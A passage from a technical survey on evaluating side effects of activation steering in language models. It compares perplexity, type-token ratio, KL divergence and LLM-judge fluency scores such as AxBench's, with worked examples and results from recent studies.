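Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared perplexity with fluency ratings on a large scale. They used Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tried to make the models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour purple, using three forms of activation steering, including contrastive activation addition, as well as prompting and light fine-tuning.

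The prompts were short and general, such as "Tell a story" or "Describe a place". For each combination of model, method and concept, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model rated them from 0 to 2 on fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept. The researchers computed perplexity with a separate 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, rather than the steered model, because they did not know how each method had changed the steered model's own probabilities.

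They also computed the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. If the seven tokens in the earlier example are seven different words, the loop has a ratio of 7/35, or 0.2. A passage that never repeats a word has a ratio of 1.

The 48 data points are averages over concepts and continuations, one for each combination of model and condition, including models with no intervention. Across these averages, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency, so ranking the combinations by perplexity gave no information about their ranking by fluency. The type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

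Their examples help explain the zero. Text repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31. The question is short, so the scorer has little context, and "carrot" is surprising after "the sound of the". Fine-tuned models also tended to write fluent but ornate sentences, which raised their perplexity. Low perplexity could therefore come from plain, fluent writing or from repetition, and high perplexity from nonsense or original writing.

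The result depends on the judge, so the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They used linear kappa to measure agreement, which corrects for chance and penalizes larger disagreements more.

| Rating | Linear kappa, judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Concept injection | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 |

The judge and the human rater gave the same fluency score to 1,004 continuations, differed by one point on 169 and by two points on 15. They agreed less on instruction following, largely because the judge tended to give higher scores. In 176 cases the judge gave 2 and the human gave 1, often because the continuation only elaborated on the instruction, for example by defining "belief" when the prompt was "Explain a belief". On a separate set of 30 examples, the human raters agreed with each other at an average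 kappa of 0.82 across the measures.

With a kappa of 0.62, single ratings can be wrong, but much of that error should average out over thousands of texts. Noisy ratings are also unlikely to explain the zero correlation, because the same ratings correlated strongly with the type-token ratio.

Better reasons for caution about the zero correlation are that the 48 averages mix models, prompting, fine-tuning and steering, that three of the methods barely affected the instruction-tuned models, and that the averages don't come from a sweep of α. In a sweep with one model and one vector, many of the differences that disrupted the ordering would disappear, and perplexity might track fluency well until the output starts looping. The study shows that output perplexity is a bad general measure of fluency, but not that the two are unrelated within a sweep.

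The type-token ratio also had some advantages in this test. The judge's instructions gave repetitive text as an example of text that should score 0 for fluency, so some of the correlation came from the instructions themselves. The researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 60% of the probability, and applied no repetition penalty. Both choices make loops more likely. With a repetition penalty, a damaged model might produce strange text that rarely repeats a word, and the ratio would be less useful.

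### What the type-token ratio misses

Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the type-token ratio would be sensitive enough for methods whose damage is subtler than repetition. A random list of different words and a short, grammatical sentence that ignores the question can both have a perfect ratio of 1.

*VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, measures repetition and gibberish separately. The least repetitive of its three steering variants did not produce the least gibberish. Ranking variants by word variety alone could therefore favour one that produces more gibberish.

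In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested a range of steering strengths on models that were summarising articles. They measured the share of distinct word pairs, which is similar to the type-token ratio. GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for faithfulness to the source.

| Strength | Distinct word pairs | Judged fluency | Judged faithfulness |
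|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Word variety follows fluency well over the whole range of strengths, but not at low strengths. Between 0 and 0.5, the share of distinct word pairs fell by 0.05 while judged fluency stayed the same or rose slightly. The judge also rated the summaries as simpler at 0.5, and Braun and colleagues note that simpler language repeats more words because it has a smaller vocabulary. The drop in variety was probably part of the intended effect.

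They also observed two stages of damage. As strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, and only later began repeating themselves. For example, one article described criticism of the airline Finnair over flights in Ukrainian airspace, but Llama-3.2-1B, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. That sentence is grammatical and not unusually repetitive, so the type-token ratio and perplexity are unlikely to detect the error.

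The type-token ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" and "of" are repeated. If steering makes answers longer, the ratio can fall without any loss of fluency. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same number of words from each answer.

Repetition and implausible wording are different failures, so it makes sense to measure both. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports the change in perplexity alongside limits on repeated words, word pairs and four-word sequences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two into one score, which rises with the square of the share of distinct word pairs and falls with perplexity. In the seven-token example, only 7 of the loop's 34 word pairs are distinct. Squaring that share gives 0.04, which outweighs the loop's fourfold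 perplexity advantage over a sentence with no repeated pairs. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but separate numbers are more informative because they show which failure occurred.

### The case for perplexity

Perplexity needs only one pass of a model over each text, with no rubric and no written judgement, so researchers can compute it at every strength in a sweep. It is also continuous, whereas a judge that rates fluency 0, 1 or 2 may give the top score to two models whose predictions differ measurably.

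Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models even though it is unreliable for judging individual texts. But the zero correlation they found counts against this suggestion, because it came from comparing averages across models and methods. The suggestion is more convincing for loss on fixed text, where a steered model cannot improve its score by repeating itself.

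Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a compact decoder-only transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly. The paper also shows that choosing between models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common in ordinary text, so perplexity is still worth measuring, alongside other metrics.

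In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) introduce LocUS, a method that steers a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They measured the steered model's perplexity on fixed text, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and treated anything above twice the unsteered value as degraded.

Perplexity can reveal side effects of steering that MMLU misses. On Mistral-7B, LocUS cut the share of positive film-review continuations from 63% to about 1%. MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.624, but perplexity rose from 6.8 to 11.6. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, steering against sycophancy left MMLU almost unchanged but raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4, just inside the limit. The pattern held at 67 billion parameters, where perplexity on the film-review task rose from 5.8 to 9.2 and MMLU changed by only 0.001.

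Tallini and colleagues use perplexity to check that the output is not gibberish, but they measure it on Wikipedia articles rather than on the output. These rises show that the steered model has become worse at predicting the openings of those articles. Part of that could come from a preference for negative words, which the steering was meant to produce. Judging whether the reviews are fluent requires examining the reviews themselves.

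SteerScope goes further by omitting both kinds of perplexity from its eleven cost metrics, which do include judged fluency. Yang and colleagues' omission does not show that loss on fixed text is redundant.

### The text and the scorer change the number

Some kinds of text are more predictable than others. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) found that three models generally had lower perplexity on mathematics than on other datasets, and their highest perplexity was on ordinary language tasks. Mathematical notation is more regular, so the lower perplexity does not mean that mathematics was easier for them. Two steering papers can therefore report different amounts of degradation for the same vector if one measures loss on equations and the other on news.

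Researchers can also choose the text they measure perplexity on to check for a specific kind of harm. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* examines whether steering trained only on English does more harm in other languages, which English Wikipedia alone could not show. It reports perplexity on mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, where steering raised perplexity by similar proportions in every language.

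Absolute perplexities are hard to compare between models, even on identical text. On the same Wikipedia openings, the unsteered instruction-tuned models in the LocUS tests had perplexities of 7.2 for Mistral, 9.4 for Llama and 10.7 for DeepSeek. A perplexity of 10.7 would therefore be a rise of almost 50% for Mistral but no change for DeepSeek. Some of these gaps may come from how each model splits text into tokens. If two models both have a total loss of 250 nats on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4. It is much safer to compare each model's relative change from its own unsteered perplexity.

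Output perplexity has the same problem with its scoring model, and it also has no obvious ideal value. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69 when measured with GPT-2, while rewrites by a fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a perplexity of only 9.03. The rewrites were far more predictable than the human texts, but that doesn't mean they were better written. Steered text is therefore worth reading when its perplexity is below the unsteered baseline, as well as when it is far above it.

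Small changes in form can also raise perplexity. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from their Wikipedia passages, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Short passages also tended to have much higher perplexity than long ones, because the scorer predicts the first few tokens with little context. If steering shortens a model's answers or makes it omit the final full stop, output perplexity can rise even though the writing is as good as before.

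Finally, a few extreme texts can dominate the average. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that mean output perplexity rose under steering on one of its two datasets, mainly because of an outlier spike in one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. Suppose 99 texts have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 10,000. The mean is 110, the median is 10, and averaging the losses before exponentiating gives 10.7 if the texts are equally long. The mean greatly overstates the damage to a typical text, while the other two measures barely reflect the one that collapsed. Reporting the median together with the share of collapsed texts avoids both problems.

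## What does KL divergence from the unsteered model tell us?

Perplexity depends on which tokens a text happens to contain. KL divergence instead compares everything the two models predict at a given point. If p is the unsteered model's next-token distribution and q is the steered model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z)·log(p(z)/q(z))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is in nats, is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If real text followed the unsteered model's probabilities exactly, KL(p‖q) would equal the rise in loss on that text.

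### The two directions

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in terms of which mistakes each order penalizes most. KL(unsteered‖steered) becomes large when steering removes words that the model would often have used, while KL(steered‖unsteered) becomes large when steering adds words that the model would almost never have used.

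The table gives both for the earlier joy example, where the words "table", "pleasant" and "joyful" start at probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The last column is an approximation derived below.

| α | Unsteered to steered | Steered to unsteered | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 2.54 | 2.62 |
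| 10 | 13.5 | 2.99 | 16.4 |

The two directions of KL divergence have similar values when steering is weak but differ when it is strong. In this example, KL from the steered to the unsteered model cannot exceed 3.00 nats. It reaches that limit when the steered model always writes "joyful", because the unsteered model gave that word a probability of 0.05 and −log 0.05 is 3.00. KL in the other direction has no upper limit, because the steered model's probability of "table" keeps shrinking towards zero as steering gets stronger. A reader therefore needs to know the direction to interpret a KL of 2.5 nats for a strongly steered model.

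### Tokens and prefixes

A reported KL also depends on how many tokens it covers. Sadeghi and Becker compare only the next token after each sentence. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit of whether steering effects are specific to the intended concept, uses 16 tokens. A value of 0.1 nats over 16 tokens is about 0.006 per token if it is a sum, and 0.1 per token if it is an average. Since KL grows with the square of steering strength when the strength is small, the average would imply steering four times as strong as the sum would.

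Measuring KL over more than one token also requires choosing the prefixes, which are the text before each prediction. For whole responses, the KL from the steered to the unsteered model is the sum of the next-token KLs at every position, averaged over prefixes that the steered model generated. Like loss on fixed text, KL on fixed text misses drift, where one mistake leads to another.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of the whole-response KL into a direct part, from the change to the current token's distribution, and an indirect part, from the changed context of every later token. For weak steering and a fixed response length, the indirect part is negligible compared with the direct part. But the bound on the error sums contributions from all the other positions, so drift can be larger in longer answers. KL measured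 on fixed prefixes leaves out the indirect part, so it is a reasonable summary of weak steering but probably an underestimate for strong steering over hundreds of tokens.

### Why neutral text?

On prompts where the target behaviour should appear, most of the KL may be the change the researcher wanted. In the joy example at α = 1, the probability of a joy word rises from 0.30 to 0.60. That rise accounts for 0.18 of the 0.21 nats, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the changed balance between "pleasant" and "joyful". A perfect intervention would still have a KL of 0.18 on this prompt, so a lower KL is not necessarily better.

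The usual solution is to measure KL on neutral text, such as encyclopaedia sentences, where steering should ideally change almost nothing. A joy vector should perhaps still affect a Wikipedia sentence about a wedding, but using neutral text removes most of the ambiguity about whether a change is intended.

Park and colleagues separate wanted from unwanted change on a single prompt. They list pairs of words that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother" for a male-to-female vector, and merge each pair into one item. The off-target KL is the KL over the merged list, so it includes shifts in probability from "father" to "friend" but not from "father" to "mother".

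Experiments on Gemma-3-4B steered the vector that the model uses directly to score tokens. Adding a concept vector often shifted probability to unrelated words, and off-target KL rose as the target concept's probability approached 1. The proposed alternative, dual steering, follows a curved path so that the expected output moves in a straight line, and it kept off-target KL lower. For some vectors, plain addition also kept off-target KL low, but the ranking of the off-target words still changed.

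KL divergence can be tiny even when steering changes which token is most probable. If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.24 and steering swaps them, the KL is only 0.0016 nats. A model that always picks the most probable token would then choose a different one, and all the text after it could differ too.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a slightly different quantity. It removes the concept words, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes KL over those. Suppose the concept words are "father" and "mother", and steering changes the probabilities of "father", "mother", "friend" and "boss" from 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. A fifth of the total probability has moved from the concept words to the other two. Park's version gives 0.08 nats, but the *FishBack* version gives zero because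 "friend" is still three times as likely as "boss". Off-target KLs are therefore comparable only if the concept words are handled the same way in each.

### Small pushes: half the variance

Suppose steering adds δ(z) to the score of each token z. The softmax then gives

KL(p‖q) = log Σ p(z)·exp(δ(z)) − Σ p(z)·δ(z)

Expanding the logarithm for small δ gives the mean of δ plus half its variance, plus smaller terms. The mean cancels, leaving

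KL ≈ ½ · Var(δ)

with the variance taken over the unsteered model's predictions. In the joy example, where δ is α times each word's log-odds M, this gives the same 0.16α² as the formula for the loss. The last column of the table shows it.

Entesari and colleagues write the same result in terms of the steering vector. They add a vector u to the final hidden state, immediately before the model multiplies it by a matrix W to get the scores, so δ = Wu and

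KL ≈ ½·uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predicted distribution is to a small push in each direction. At this point in the network, uᵀFu is exactly the variance of the score changes. The only approximation is treating KL as half that variance.

This formula shows why vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Take four changes to the scores in the joy example, all with a length of 0.224:

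| What the push raises | KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| "table" only | 0.0053 |
| "pleasant" by 0.1 and "joyful" by 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| "joyful" only | 0.0012 |
| All three equally | 0 |

Changing the score of a likely word shifts a lot of probability, changing the score of a rare word shifts little, and raising every score equally shifts none. In a real model, W also stretches some directions more than others, so KL varies even more between vectors u of the same length. The length of u sets only an upper limit, because KL cannot exceed half the squared length of Wu.

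Entesari and colleagues use the formula as a penalty. As the model answers a prompt, their method learns a separate vector for each token position to raise a reward score while keeping uᵀFu small. On preference and coding tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, it found the highest-reward responses on average in six of seven settings. Diversity and coherence were comparable to those of Best-of-N, which generates several responses and keeps the best. These results support the method as a way to search for good answers, but they don't measure how much damage a fixed steering vector does.

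### What a mid-layer push adds

Most steering happens in the middle of the network, where later layers transform the push before it reaches the scores. To first order, a push αv arrives at the end as αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the steered one. The formula becomes

KL ≈ ½α²·vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

The curvature of the later layers adds no second-order term of its own to KL. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows this for pushes on input tokens, and the same argument works at any layer. The curvature term is multiplied by the slope of KL at the unsteered output, which is zero because KL is at its minimum there. Curvature affects KL only for larger pushes. However, J is different for every prompt, and the formula may be accurate over a narrower range than at the output.

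Wang and colleagues computed G exactly on GPT-2 Small. At the layers they studied, the median effective rank of G, roughly the number of directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 residual stream dimensions. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a coarser calculation that kept only 50 directions gave an effective rank below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions (about eight) at early and middle layers. Because a few directions in a middle layer strongly affect the next token and most barely affect it, scaling two vectors to the same length does little to equalise their side effects.

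FishBack uses G to find the push that produces a given concept change with the least KL. Wang and colleagues tested it on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", comparing methods at the same concept probability. Contrastive activation addition had a higher off-target KL than FishBack, by a median factor of 1.4 on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen. FishBack did better than this simple mean difference in about 70% of individual cases. On the larger models, FishBack had no advantage over an otherwise identical method without G at the deepest layers tested. A single token can determine a verb ending, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to steering the tone or content of a long answer.

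The formula can also set a limit on α. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steered reasoning models towards shorter working in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. They derived an upper bound on KL that includes the curvature of the later layers, and chose the largest strength that kept the bound under 0.001 nats. However, they estimated the model's sensitivity to steering as the median across 50 hidden states. About half of those states are more sensitive than the median, so the limit does not strictly hold for every token.

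### Larger pushes: from a square to a line

In the joy example the quadratic formula is too low at α = 4 but too high at α = 10.

This happens because the curvature of KL at any α equals the variance of M under the steered model, while the formula uses the unsteered variance throughout. The steered variance rises from 0.33 at α = 0 to 0.58 at α = 1, then falls to 0.09 by α = 4, when most of the probability is on "joyful". KL then has almost no curvature and grows almost linearly, as the loss does, although in a real transformer KL eventually levels off.

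Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found that KL from the unsteered model rose almost linearly with the amplification multiplier in Gemma-2-2B. They tried to make the model swap one fact for another, such as one US state's capital for another's, by suppressing groups of features related to the first and amplifying features related to the second. For ten pairs of states, they measured KL at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20. A straight line fitted well for eight of the ten pairs, with R² above 0.93. KL levelled off above a multiplier of about 50.

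The resemblance to the joy example is weak. Three points are weak evidence of a straight line, and the fitted lines cross the vertical axis at 5 to 14 nats, whereas the straight part of the joy curve, extended back to α = 0, would cross at −3. A positive crossing means either that suppressing the first state's features already caused a large KL or that the curve rose steeply before the multiplier reached 5. In the second case, the straight stretch would be part of the approach to the plateau, a stage the simple example does not have.

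A KL of 12 nats is an enormous disturbance. It means that steering makes tokens sampled from the unsteered model about 160,000 times less likely, on a geometric average. In Birardi and Paulo's 30 observations, a very high KL was a good sign that the intervention had failed, but a lower one did not mean that it had worked. No swap succeeded at 12 nats or more, and only 7 of 19 succeeded below that.

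### KL per unit of effect

Dividing a steering vector's effect by its KL favours weak steering, whatever the vector, because effect starts out proportional to α and KL to α². *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind, defining efficiency as the gain in the target token's probability divided by the KL on unrelated prompts. In the joy example, the gain in joy words per nat of KL falls from 15 at α = 0.1 to 1.4 at α = 1 and 0.19 at α = 4, all with the same vector.

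Dividing the effect by the square root of KL works better. The same three strengths then give 0.61, 0.66 and 0.36, so the score is nearly constant until the effect begins to saturate. Comparing methods at the same KL or the same effect is better still, because the two don't have to be combined into one score.

The same paper reports that, across 27 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, steering vector length correlated at 0.96 with KL on unrelated prompts. This is compatible with the point about equal lengths, because length will dominate the comparison if some vectors are much longer than others, and differences in direction matter most once lengths are equal.

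Ratios that measure side effects can use quantities other than KL. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 SAE features in each of four models, always at α = 1. The main side-effect measure was the number of features in a later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in the scores. This can reveal internal changes that have not yet affected the next token. It also depends on steering strength, because a feature counts fully once it passes the 0.05 threshold and not at all before.

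### Comparing directions at the same KL

Sadeghi and Becker used a fixed KL to test whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers best. A probe is a direction that gives each hidden state a score, and a good probe separates, for example, true answers from false ones. The researchers built a series of directions ranging from such a probe to the difference of means. They steered LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B along each direction at six strengths and measured the KL on 200 neutral WikiText sentences.

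For each model and concept, the comparison used the KL that the difference-of-means direction produced at a modest strength, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. Every other direction's effect was estimated at that same KL by interpolating between the strengths tested. Because KL grows with the square of the strength, the interpolation used the square root of KL.

For truthfulness, the best probes were poor steering vectors. They ranked a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time, but at equal KL they moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The probes were only partly aligned with the difference of means (cosine between 0.25 and 0.46), and within the same KL budget they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, which was not enough to compensate. They also remained well behind at a quarter of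 that budget and at four times it.

For sentiment, by contrast, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. This result is less robust than the truthfulness result, because the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker built the directions from the same kind of text that they steered.

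Steering towards "I don't know" turned 44%, 30% and 18% of the models' uncertain wrong answers into abstentions. Steering in a random direction with the same KL divergence on neutral text did so for 7%, 9% and 1%. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the vector, but some was not, because a perturbation in any direction could change answers that were nearly tied.

Luo and colleagues examined this baseline in much more detail. They compared an anti-sycophancy vector, made with contrastive activation addition, with 960 other directions in Qwen3-14B, scaling each to produce between 0.09 and 0.11 nats of KL on neutral prompts. They used only those prompts to search for each coefficient, so nobody could tune a direction to reduce sycophancy.

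At this budget the real vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23, measured in logits. Random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. This is more surprising than it may seem. For a small push, the effect at a fixed KL should be

effect ≈ √(2·KL) · (v·g)/√(vᵀFv)

where g is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Reversing v reverses the effect, so random directions should average out to zero. That they did not suggests that disturbing this model tends to reduce sycophancy in this test regardless of direction, and that 0.1 nats is beyond the range where the small-push formula tells the whole story.

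The effect also depended on how closely a direction resembled the real vector, but with steeply diminishing returns:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction of the steering vector clearly matters, since reversing it reversed the outcome. But a direction with a cosine of only 0.30 achieved almost three quarters of the effect. Beating random vectors at equal KL is therefore good evidence that direction matters, but it does little to show that a researcher has found the one direction that represents the concept. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model and pools directions built in different ways, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

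One group of 320 controls came from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, with the positive and negative labels randomly swapped within pairs. Four of these controls outperformed the real vector, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were not independent of it. The real vector failed the audit's preset threshold against this group, although it passed against the random directions. The audit can be passed, since a vector for switching from English to French passed in full in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

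### Equal KL, unequal harm

Matching KL on neutral text makes comparisons fairer, but only for the text and tokens measured. Sadeghi and Becker warn that "equal K need not imply equal disruption of task-specific behavior", where K is their KL on neutral sentences. For example, a vector that badly impairs arithmetic might barely affect the next word of an encyclopaedia sentence, so it could have the same KL as a vector that only makes the model a little more likely to write "however".

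The mean can also hide a large change in a few sentences. A mean KL of 0.002 nats over 200 sentences could come from a tiny change in every sentence, or from a KL of 0.4 nats in one sentence and zero in the rest. Reporting a high percentile alongside the mean would distinguish the two cases.

KL also increases when steering improves the model's predictions, so a positive KL doesn't necessarily mean damage. In the version of the joy example where real text contains more joy words than the model predicts, a push of α = 0.39 lowers the loss on real text by 0.031 nats, even though its KL from the unsteered model is 0.028 nats.

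Luo and colleagues found a practical case of the same problem. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and one where the user was right, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering against sycophancy improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as would be expected if the vector made the model contradict people in general. The vectors had gone through the same KL matching as all the others, and only the prompts with a correct user revealed this side effect.

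## How far can fluency scores from a language-model judge be trusted?

Researchers calculate perplexity and KL divergence from token probabilities, so neither measure directly tests whether an answer makes sense as a reply. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against a written rubric, can do that. Researchers fill in a prompt template with the steered response and any necessary context, such as the original instruction or a description of the target concept. The template defines each score and includes instructions to give a short explanation followed by a number in a fixed format, which a program then extracts.

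### AxBench and its choice of strength

Many steering papers borrow their rubric from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: how clearly the target concept appears, whether the response addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is.

The benchmark covers 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature descriptions and two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, each steered at two layers. For every concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten general user requests and generated responses of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering factors. They multiplied each factor by the largest activation recorded for that concept to get α. For each method and concept, they used five of the requests to choose the factor with the best overall score and the other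 five to compute the reported score.

Five responses per factor are very few for choosing among 14 factors. Suppose every factor works equally well, scoring 1.5 on 30% of responses and 0 on the rest, for a true average of 0.45. If the responses are independent, the highest-scoring factor will still average about 0.99 on its five selection requests by chance. Scoring the chosen factor on held-out requests corrects this, because those requests weren't used to choose it. When the factors do differ, a worse factor can still score highest by chance during selection, and the reported score then understates what the method could achieve.

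The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, is used to choose the factor and to score the final responses, so using held-out requests does not remove its biases. If it misses some kind of failure, the procedure will favour factors that cause that failure.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) runs AxBench with the original judge and prompts to compare two trained methods. Unlike the original, it chooses each concept's training rate using the other 499 concepts. This bases the choice on far more responses but cannot adjust for a concept that needs an unusual setting.

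### The harmonic mean

If C, I and F are the concept, instruction and fluency scores, the overall score of a response is

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. This is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down further than it would an ordinary average. Scores of (2, 1, 1) give 1.2 and scores of (1, 2, 2) give 1.5, whereas their ordinary averages are 1.33 and 1.67.

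With three whole-number scores, the only possible results are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The largest jump is from 0 to 1, so a method's average depends heavily on how often it avoids a zero.

The order of averaging and combining scores also matters. Suppose half of a method's responses score (2, 2, 0), meaning broken text full of the concept, and the other half score (0, 2, 2), meaning a good answer without the concept. The harmonic mean for every response is 0, so the method averages 0. Averaging each of the three scores across responses first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, a respectable score for a method that never succeeds. AxBench combines the scores for each response before averaging.

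The overall score is a poor measure of the loss of quality from steering, because it also depends on how strongly the concept appears. An unsteered model that answers perfectly scores 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 0, the same as gibberish. In the same order, responses scoring (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) tie at 1.5, although only the second has strayed from the instruction. *Steerable by Design* (2026) measures the effect of steering with the concept score, and the loss of quality separately with the harmonic mean of instruction and fluency. When it tests an attacker who tries to remove the concept, it reports concept and fluency separately to show how much the removal reduces quality.

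### What methods have scored

In the original AxBench results, prompting averaged 0.894 across the four combinations of model and layer, difference of means 0.239, and SAE features 0.165. A response scores 0 overall if any of its three ratings is 0, and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so between 12% and 24% of responses avoided a zero with difference of means, and between 8% and 17% with SAE features. At least three quarters of the responses from either method therefore got a zero on at least one rating, even at the steering factor chosen for each concept.

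Later methods have done much better. The table gives overall scores for steering at layer 20, with prompting for comparison.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

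ReFT-r1, from the AxBench paper, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description. The leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository lists an average of 0.917 for HyperSteer and 0.894 for prompting, but HyperSteer's average covers only the two settings in the table. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014.

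Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*. It uses interventions at every layer, trained to reproduce a steering prompt's effect on the model's activations. A-PSR scored better overall than prompting because its concept scores were higher, but on the 2-billion-parameter model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAS, which moves activations in several learned steps. The table shows its results on concepts used in training. On new concepts, it scored 1.015 and 1.113, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. FLAS used one fixed strength throughout.

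The low SAE scores are partly due to wrong feature labels. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with that feature produces something other than the described concept, and the judge correctly gives a concept score of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. On the 9-billion-parameter model, this brought SAE scores close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 in the original benchmark. The SAE scores were still lower than those for prompting.

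Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one value for all features. However, *AxBench* states that the steering factor was chosen independently for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose more carefully, with 20 responses per strength and repeated cross-validation, so better selection may account for some of the improvement.

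### What counts as fluent

Judges use different scales, and the words "fluency" and "coherence" do not always refer to the same thing. AxBench's rubric defines fluency as whether the response is correct, coherent English, and scores relevance separately. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) rates fluency from 1 to 5. Heyman and Vandeputte use a coherence score from 0 to 100, given by a judge whose original instructions required proper English. Fan and colleagues' judge assigned a category instead of a number, and only a coherent answer to the prompt could count as a success.

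In the first section's example, a model answered a request for a pasta recipe with three polished paragraphs about bridesmaids, which shows how much the definition of fluency matters.

| Rubric | Likely verdict on the bridesmaid answer |
|---|---|
| AxBench, fluency | 2 out of 2 |
| AxBench, instruction | 0 out of 2 |
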